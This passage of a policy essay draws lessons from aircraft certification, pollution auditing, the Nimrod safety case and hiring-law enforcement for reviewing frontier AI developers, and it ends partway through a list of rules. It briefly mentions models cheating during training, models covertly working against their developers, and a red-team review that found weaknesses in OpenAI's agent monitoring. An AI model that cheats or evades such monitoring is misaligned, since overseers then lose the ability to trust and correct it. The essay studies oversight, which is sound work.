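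Boeing's own safety assessment was also out of date. Its engineers considered MCAS most critical at high speed, so they did not update the assessment when they extended the software to low speeds. The assessment covered revision C of the software's requirements, but the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E.

Yet the Department of Transportation inspector general's report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. An inspector who checked only for that would have had little to report. FAA engineers first reviewed MCAS in detail after the first crash, and, according to Insurance Journal (2020), some of them had not seen a full picture of how it worked until then.

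The international team did not blame delegation itself, which is common worldwide and gives regulators access to a pool of experts. The US had recorded only one airline passenger death in more than ten years under a system that relied on delegation. The team believed the FAA would probably have obtained a safer design if it had been more involved with MCAS, which is plausible but impossible to test.

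*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, went further and blamed "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. More engineers would help with a shortage of expertise but would not necessarily end capture. The international team saw signs of both problems. It thought the FAA office might be too small, and it reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

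Expertise also does little good if nobody acts on it in time. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that MAX planes might crash 15 more times if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix that it expected to finish by July 2019, but a second plane crashed that March.

### A regulator with specialists

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) employs specialists who assess nuclear operators' safety cases, so it is much better equipped to judge a plan than the meat inspectors were. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the government appointed to propose reforms, said in its interim report that the UK has a strong safety record and a well-respected regulatory system. ONR's *Satisfactory performance in UK nuclear industry reports regulator* (2025) reports that most inspections in 2024/25 found good compliance. Significant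 events fell slightly, while incidents overall rose by 16%.

This is consistent with skilled regulation working but doesn't prove it. ONR is reporting on an industry it oversees, and a rise in recorded incidents may only mean that operators reported more of them. Britain also has too few nuclear sites for anyone to infer much about the risk of a disaster from the absence of one.

In its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce complained mainly about delay and cost. It blamed a system that "punishes failure but cannot reward success" and officials who protect themselves with complex procedures at the expense of results. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the taskforce also wanted operators to write safety cases for their own use again, not as "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

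The government had asked the taskforce for radical reforms to help the industry build, so the taskforce was likely to find too much regulation, but its point about safety cases still deserves serious attention. A regulator who can read a safety case critically makes it harder for an operator to submit a shallow one. But the operator may then write the case for the regulator instead of for the engineers who run the reactor, and those engineers may stop reading it.

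### Who talks to the regulator?

A regulator learns a good deal from what a firm's employees are willing to tell her. In *Governing Inside the Organization*, Gray and Silbey (2014) drew on fieldwork in trucking, manufacturing and scientific research. They found that people saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, and that these views varied even within one organisation, depending on people's expertise, how much freedom they had in their work, and how often they dealt with regulators.

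Most earlier researchers had watched inspectors deal with managers and treated the firm as if it had a single attitude. An inspector who meets only managers could make the same mistake. A technician who sees her as an ally might mention a hazard that the plan leaves out, while one who sees her as a threat might answer only the questions she asks. Gray and Silbey expect these attitudes to affect compliance, but present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

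Boeing's procedures did little to encourage such conversations. Employees acting for the FAA had to try to settle a problem inside their unit before taking it to the agency's experts. They could contact the FAA directly on some technical questions, but had to summarize the conversation for the unit. The international team recommended that these employees be able to speak to FAA specialists without fear of reprisal.

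Gray and Silbey also mention a warning that researchers pay too much attention to regulatory failures and neglect successes such as air safety. The 737 MAX case shows how a regulator can lose sight of a danger, but not how often that happens.

### Can public bodies judge how developers train AI?

Several public bodies now have some role in checking frontier developers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, receives reports of serious AI incidents. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation began by testing models that developers chose to share. These bodies have different legal powers, but all need staff who understand how developers train and test models.

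The size of a regulator's staff or budget is a poor guide to whether it has people who can judge a safety process. FSIS had 7,500 inspectors but only 32 officers trained to judge a plan. Better questions are how many staff could find a serious mistake in a developer's safety assessment, and whether they would see the assessment early enough to act on it.

Suppose a developer promises that monitoring software will search 5% of the model's work during training for signs of cheating. Anyone who can read the developer's safety framework can check that the promise exists. A regulator needs the monitoring logs to check that the developer keeps it. She also has to know which kinds of cheating the software would miss, and whether a 5% sample is large enough to catch rare ones, to judge whether the plan is good. She might need to plant examples of cheating herself, which requires both skill and access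 to the system.

Much of that skill is inside the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California's frontier AI law leaves developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies the job of verifying their claims. The report concludes that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Until it does, the state will find it easier to accept developers' claims than to check them.

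The 737 MAX case also suggests asking the developer which version it assessed, which a regulator could do without being an expert. A developer might evaluate one saved copy of a model and then train it further before release, or change the grader halfway through a run. The regulator could require a new assessment after certain changes. Developers make too many changes for her to review them all, but she shouldn't let the developer alone decide which ones matter, because Boeing's engineers sincerely thought the low-speed change did not call for a new assessment.

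### Hiring experts without being captured

Paying experts more is the most direct remedy, but it takes time as well as money. Congress turned down FSIS's request for money to hire consumer safety officers in fiscal year 2000, and retraining existing staff took longer than FSIS had expected. An AI regulator that starts hiring after an accident may wait years for the skills it needs.

Higher pay also reduces the temptation to leave for a developer, but seldom removes it. A reviewer who hopes to work for a developer may be lenient with it. She may instead be stricter, because a developer might prefer to hire reviewers who have shown they can find difficult problems. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether anyone can see how good her reviews were.

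People already move between jobs in this small field. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one co-author has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and the state gained someone who had studied the law it has to carry out. A ban on all such moves would exclude many of the people who know the subject best. A waiting period before a reviewer joins a company she has reviewed would exclude fewer of them, though it might still deter some candidates.

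Secondments, in which a company lends an employee to the regulator for a year or two, bring in up-to-date knowledge quickly. But the employee expects to go back, which creates a conflict of interest. Boeing's certification staff had a stronger conflict because they did the FAA's work while Boeing was still their employer. The regulator can keep a secondee away from her own company's files, but she might still see a rival's secrets, or overlook a bad practice because her own company does the same thing.

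Governments could also share an evaluation body. There are few frontier developers, and regulators in different places need the same rare skills, so one strong team might be better than several weak ones. The British taskforce made a similar argument when it proposed merging the defence nuclear regulator into ONR, partly to improve technical capability. ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) describes arrangements for ONR to lead on major projects that involve several regulators. But everyone who relies on a shared team will share its mistakes, as seafood inspectors did with the FDA's guide. Private auditors could also add expertise, but they have their own conflicts of interest.

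Access to internal models and training records would make a regulator less dependent on what a company chooses to tell her, but it would not replace expertise. Meat inspectors could walk around the plant every day and still miss the flaws in its safety plan. Access also creates a security risk, which the regulator can reduce by testing models on the developer's premises instead of taking copies away.

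A regulator can also test its own reviewers. It could give them a safety assessment that deliberately omits a serious hazard and count how many notice the omission. FSIS did something similar when it sent a second group of reviewers to plants its inspectors had already checked, and learned that the inspectors were missing basic defects. Such tests could also reveal capture, for example if reviewers caught fewer faults in assessments from companies that often hire the regulator's staff.

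## Who should review a firm's safety claims, and who should choose and pay the reviewer?

A regulator with too few experts can have outsiders review firms' safety claims. They need the skill to find mistakes and a reason to report them. They may lose that reason if the firm chooses and pays them, because an auditor who reports problems can lose the client to a more lenient competitor. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

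### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Normally the plant chooses and pays the auditor. The scheme's safeguards included barring firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row and letting the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

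*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the audits were unreliable anyway. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid about $480 on average, but visiting a typical textile plant three times and testing the samples would have cost about $800, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave them little more than a formal review.

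The researchers had engineering colleges repeat some of the auditors' measurements. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 73% of plants at 75 to 100% of the legal limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, switched to a new system for two years. It had four parts:

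- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

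Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The improvement was incomplete, because auditors in the new system still reported 39% of plants as just below the limit for particles, while the engineers reported 14%.

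About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The worst polluters probably cut the most because honest audits put them at the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

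The size of the fall is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers thought these readings were genuine because the same plants had violated the limits before.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Some evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy may have had its own effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. But the bonus began for all auditors in the new system at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

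Duflo's team argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could collect a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked her readings. Checks would be a weak incentive if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business. A government that copied only the central fund should therefore not expect the same results.

The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effect might weaken over a longer period, for instance if the engineers who checked the readings began to collude with the auditors.

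### Training and familiarity

Large companies also send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check whether they follow the company's code of conduct. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also recorded fewer when the audit team had less training or experience, had visited that supplier before, or was all male.

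A low count of violations can mean that the auditors missed some or that the factory had few. A team might find fewer on its second visit because the supplier had fixed the problems from the first. Auditors were not assigned at random, so suppliers that paid for their own audits may have differed from the rest in other ways. The finding about payment is more credible than the others because it agrees with the results from Gujarat.

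A new auditor may notice what her predecessor had stopped seeing, but she first has to learn how the firm works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when this learning takes a lot of work, as it does for financial accounts. Learning an AI developer's training systems probably takes a lot of work too.

### The safety case for the Nimrod

A pollution auditor reports a measurement, but a safety case reviewer has to judge an argument and look for gaps in it. Unlike a checklist, a safety case requires the firm to explain why it considers its system safe. But an author who is already sure of the conclusion may collect only evidence that supports it.

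On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case, completed about 18 months earlier, should have identified this danger.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the safety case, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, according to an extract from the review on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called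 the result "a lamentable job from start to finish".

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to search hard for hazards, and the safety case became what he called a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise (*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, extract published by Parallel Project Training). The flying record was also weak evidence of safety, since even 30 years without an accident would be compatible with a yearly accident risk of nearly 10%.

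Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) says that the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had little contact with those who knew the aircraft. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, helped write it, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. Its writers had not closed off or properly reduced 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed Nimrod XV230.

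He found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents, giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors then checked whether the consultants had followed the process and tended to ignore the substance. A former railway inspector had already made much the same complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

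The Nimrod case also shows that independence is not enough, because the project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ. *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* (Human Factors 101) notes that the ministry accepted BAE's work with little review or challenge. Haddon-Cave regretted that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ had asked "some intelligent questions".

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety, and making them short enough for people to use. He also wanted the military to write them itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. This is consistent with the lesson from Gujarat, because the people who write a safety case need to know the aircraft well, while the reviewer must have nothing to lose by rejecting it. Haddon-Cave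 cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly's observation that projects often lack people with the skill to challenge a safety case even when they have people who can write one.

### What an adversarial reviewer needs

An adversarial reviewer's first duty is to look for evidence that the safety claim is false. A reviewer of the Nimrod might have asked where fuel and hot pipes were close together, and what would happen if the fuel leaked. She could then have gone to Kinloss and asked the maintenance crews how often they found leaks. The aircraft had a history of fuel leaks going back to the 1970s.

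The reviewer needs access to the underlying evidence, because a firm's summary will contain only what its writers thought important. She also needs enough time to follow up what she finds and finish before the firm makes its decision. Even an excellent report on the Nimrod's fuel system would have been too late in October 2006, because the crew of XV230 had died that September.

Employees must also be able to tell the reviewer about problems without endangering their careers, because someone who has been at the firm for a month may not know what to ask.

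Finally, the reviewer needs the freedom to publish, which matters even when the firm reads her whole report. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI developer's safety claim conceals a serious fault. A friendly reviewer would find and report 10% of such faults, while an adversarial one would find and report 80%. Neither raises false alarms.

| Reviewer | Share of faults that the public hears about | Chance of a fault after a clean public report |
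|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 10% | 28% |
| Adversarial, but the developer secretly blocks half her findings | 40% | 20% |
| Adversarial and free to publish | 80% | 8% |

Readers learn little from the friendly reviewer's clean report, which should lower their estimate of the chance of a fault only from 30% to 28%. The adversarial reviewer's clean report is much more reassuring, unless the developer can secretly withhold some of her findings. In that case the developer still learns about the faults and can fix them, but the public can't tell whether she found none or the developer withheld them. If she is allowed to announce that the developer has withheld something, readers will know not to treat a lack of reported faults as good news.

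A reviewer who earned a bonus for every fault might fill her report with trivial ones. Gujarat avoided this problem by paying auditors for accuracy rather than for the number of violations they reported.

### The case against it

Adversarial review takes time, which is a disadvantage for a company racing its competitors. Engineers have to stop work to answer questions, and a release may be delayed. The delay is easiest to justify when a mistake would do great harm and be hard to reverse.

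It also exposes secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the AI developer cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. This is a good reason to let reviewers see more than they may publish, but a weaker reason to let the developer alone decide what they may publish, since an embarrassing finding can easily look commercially sensitive to the company.

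Some delay before publication is also reasonable, because attackers could otherwise exploit a weakness before the company had repaired it. OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before they become public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Without a fixed deadline, however, a company could delay a report until nobody cared about it.

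Review may also make firms guarded. Engineers who expect a critical outsider to read their notes may stop writing down their doubts, which would make it harder for the firm to find its own mistakes. Nobody measured candour in Gujarat, but stricter audits did not noticeably drive plants out of the scheme. In the second year, 70% of plants in the new system submitted an audit, compared with 64% in the old one, a difference that could be due to chance.

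### Who reviews frontier developers?

AI companies have for some time invited outsiders to test their models. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to also admit "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company. Both now have agreements with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI also chose Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models.

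An earlier review suggests what reviewers can find with such access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week review in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research could read OpenAI's code and internal documents and interview about a dozen staff. The two reviewers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring and described them in a 61-page report for the company's researchers and security staff.

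The newer agreements differ in what reviewers may see and publish.

| Reviewer | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto over conclusions but can require redactions of some sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
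| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describe the terms for METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe those for the other two.

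OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible reviewers and deserves some credit for acting voluntarily, but has not kept Altman's promise.

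The rules about employees are the most worrying part. If someone whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an engineer with an unwelcome concern may keep quiet. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it some control over its staff's testimony. Apollo is at least allowed to tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

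Transluce has a similar right to report which requests for access OpenAI declined and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It will also give the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to work around, because a developer may use its most capable models internally well before the public hears of them.

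### Who should choose and pay them?

Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may benefit if customers believe the models are safe.

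Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it still depends on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI will decide how much Transluce can see in the fuller assessment they plan to carry out in early 2027. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, even without pay.

Reputation may counteract this. METR reviews more than one developer, and its reports would lose their value to all of them if people stopped believing METR. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation is a stronger incentive in a market with few auditors, but say recent American history suggests it is not enough without oversight.

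A government could adapt the Gujarat system by charging every frontier developer a fee, paying reviewers from the pooled fees, and assigning them from an approved list. A developer could object to a reviewer over security or a conflict of interest, as OpenAI already can, but it would not choose the replacement. Random assignment would probably work badly because there are few qualified teams and they have different specialities. The assigning body would need to know enough to match each team to the work. State laws on AI auditors and whistleblowers could also make reviewers' rights less dependent on what each company agrees to.

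The check on the auditors is the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Two engineers who sample the same wastewater should get similar readings, but judging whether a model is safe is difficult enough that two competent teams may disagree. Paying reviewers to agree with a second team could therefore reward the most conventional answer. Testing reviewers with planted faults would be fairer because the correct answer is known.

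## What should happen when a firm skips or fails its own process?

A reviewer's report of a serious flaw in a firm's safety process will change little if the firm can ignore it without consequence. Legislators have to decide what to penalize, and their choice affects what firms write down as well as what they do.

### Four reasons to punish a firm

Suppose the law requires refineries to have safety plans, and refineries promise in those plans to inspect their pipes for corrosion every month. A regulator might punish a refinery for having no plan, for falsely claiming to have inspected its pipes, for failing to inspect them, or for a leak that happened despite the inspections.

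A penalty for having no plan is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector only has to ask for the document. It gets refineries to write plans, but a refinery with a bad plan avoids the penalty just as one with a good plan does. It also gives firms a reason to argue that the law doesn't cover them.

A penalty for false statements makes a refinery's records more trustworthy. To enforce it, the regulator only has to check whether monthly inspections took place, not whether they are frequent enough. But firms may respond by making vague commitments. If a refinery promised only to inspect its pipes "at appropriate intervals", the regulator will struggle to show that it lied.

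A penalty for not following its plan gives the refinery a reason to inspect its pipes, but discourages ambitious plans. A manager who has promised monthly inspections risks a fine whenever she is short of staff, so next year she may promise only one inspection. The regulator can set a minimum for what the plan must contain, or make the refinery justify any change that weakens it, but needs some expertise to do either.

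If a refinery faithfully follows a plan that doesn't work, only a penalty for harm applies. Such a penalty also gives managers a reason to look for hazards that no regulator has thought of. But the penalty for a rare disaster may come decades late, and a company cannot pay more than it has. If a leak does $1 billion of damage, a company worth $100 million will bear at most a tenth of the cost. Managers may also avoid recording hazards, because the records could later prove that they knew about them.

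Some refineries will have leaks despite taking every reasonable precaution. It still makes sense for them to compensate the victims, who would otherwise bear the loss. Fining a careful refinery as well is harder to justify, because other firms would learn that a serious process earns them no credit.

The penalty for having no plan should also be at least as severe as the penalty for breaking one. Otherwise, a refinery that doubts it can follow a plan is better off not having one.

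### Do inspections make workplaces safer?

California's workplace safety regulator used to choose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which let researchers measure the effect of inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not inspected. After an inspection, injuries fell by a little over 9% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The study found no effect on jobs, payroll, sales, credit ratings or whether the firm survived.

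In a review with the same title, the US Department of Labor gave a moderate rating to the evidence that inspections caused the improvement. The researchers didn't know which other workplaces had been in the regulator's lottery, so they built their own comparison group by matching firms on characteristics such as industry and region. Injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections, which makes a hidden difference between them less likely.

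The same three researchers later studied a federal programme with a proper control group. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the programme targeted workplaces with injury rates typically two to four times the national average. Their *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) reported that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. An inspection combines a visit, advice and the possibility of a fine, so neither study shows how much the fines contributed.

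Another California study bears more directly on process mandates. The state requires employers to have a written programme for preventing injuries, and John Mendeloff and colleagues at RAND examined that rule in *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (2012). When inspectors cited a firm for neglecting a specific duty, such as training workers or investigating hazards, its injury rate fell by more than 20% over the next two years. But inspectors issued such citations in only about 5% of inspections. More often they cited a firm only for lacking the written programme. Inspectors did not choose at random whom to cite, but this is some evidence for penalising firms that don't carry out their process, and not only those that haven't written one down.

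### Why threats can backfire

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. The facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. If firms only weighed the expected penalty for breaking a rule against the gain, explicit threats should have helped too.

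A facility that makes a promise under threat may only want the threat to go away. Its managers may also feel less committed to a promise they were forced to make. Or, since regulators did not choose their targets at random, they may have threatened the facilities that were already least likely to keep a promise.

Penalties are still useful. Surveillance probably works partly because a facility under close watch is more likely to be penalized for a violation. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep their promises, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". According to strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, an earlier paper by the same researchers found that self-policing can help firms with good records but is unlikely to help those with a history of violations.

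In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite had already proposed a way to combine persuasion with punishment. They arranged a regulator's options in a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspending the firm's licence and, at the top, permanently revoking it. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the firm doesn't cooperate, and moves back down when it does. An inspector who found that a refinery had missed its pipe inspections would first ask why and agree a date for catching up. She would fine it only if it missed that date too.

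Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator who starts with fines wastes money and alienates managers who would have fixed the problem willingly, while one who only persuades invites dishonest firms to take advantage. A regulator who persuades first but has severe penalties in reserve seldom has to mention them. This approach fits Short and Toffel's findings, because the firm knows somebody is watching but does not start out under threat.

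Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), objected that climbing the pyramid step by step may be wrong when the risk is catastrophic, and that a firm's conduct may depend more on its culture or its competitors than on the regulator's last move. Karen Yeung raised a problem of fairness in *Securing Compliance* (2004). Two firms that commit the same breach can receive very different penalties because one was less cooperative, even though the law may not require cooperation.

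The pyramid also depends on frequent inspections. The FDA inspected seafood plants once a year, so an inspector who moved up one step at each visit would take five years to reach the top. The regulator also has to be able to use the severe penalties. After the Supreme Beef ruling, meat companies knew that the USDA could no longer close their plants for exceeding the *Salmonella* standard. A regulator might also hesitate to close a region's only hospital, however badly it behaved.

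### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's early enforcement of its law on automated hiring tools involved little beyond the mildest measures. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that Local Law 144 bars employers from using such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

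The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, or how highly it scores them. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American employers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents in late 2023, spending up to half an hour per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the city's whole job market.

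The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit, but an outsider can't tell which one without seeing how their hiring managers weigh the scores. Some employers may have used no such tool, and others may have posted their audits where the students didn't find them. The researchers wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

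Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that line, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding a bad audit might be rational, because the fine for a single violation is $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most about $550,000 a year, while publishing it might help somebody win a much larger discrimination case.

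Employers also had little reason to expect a fine. The department's commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, said in her *Testimony* to the City Council in June 2025 that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and was taking an "education-first approach". She also said the department had not received many complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved or whether the law covers it.

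Some complaints probably got lost as well. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, warn employers not to assume this quiet period will last.

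The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained a new commissioner, Samuel Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Levine formerly led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early focus. The department also has more money, more staff and a new research division. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

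More staff should help the department find bad audits, but it will still struggle to interpret a missing one. The city could solve much of this problem by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it doesn't need one. Filing nothing would then be a violation, and an employer that misdescribed how it used a tool could face a penalty for a false statement. The drawback would be extra paperwork for employers that use no such software.

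### When honesty is the expensive choice

In New York, an employer risked a modest fine for hiding a bad audit and a lawsuit for publishing it. Employers could also avoid that choice by not commissioning an audit. According to Cunningham and Witt, a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 doesn't require bias audits, but it lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers some reason to test, though a claimant might still use a bad result against them.

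Aviation regulators faced a similar problem with pilots. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood the approach to Washington, and their airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The FAA set up a programme for reporting such incidents in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons. If the FAA learns of a pilot's mistake another way, it may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she sent NASA a report within 10 days. This protection applies only if the mistake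 was inadvertent and did not involve a crime or an accident, and if she had no violations in the previous five years.

Pilots, controllers and others have since filed more than a million reports, which shows that they trust the programme enough to use it. We can't infer from this how many accidents it has prevented, because flying has become safer for many other reasons too.

A firm can save money by postponing a repair, whereas a pilot gains nothing by flying too low. Regulators who protect firms that report their own faults therefore also have to make sure that those firms don't profit from the faults.

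### A rule for disclosed faults

One workable rule would have four parts:

- A firm that finds a fault pays no fine for it if the firm reports it within a few weeks and repairs it by an agreed date.
- The firm still compensates anyone the fault has harmed and gives up any money it saved by leaving the fault in place.
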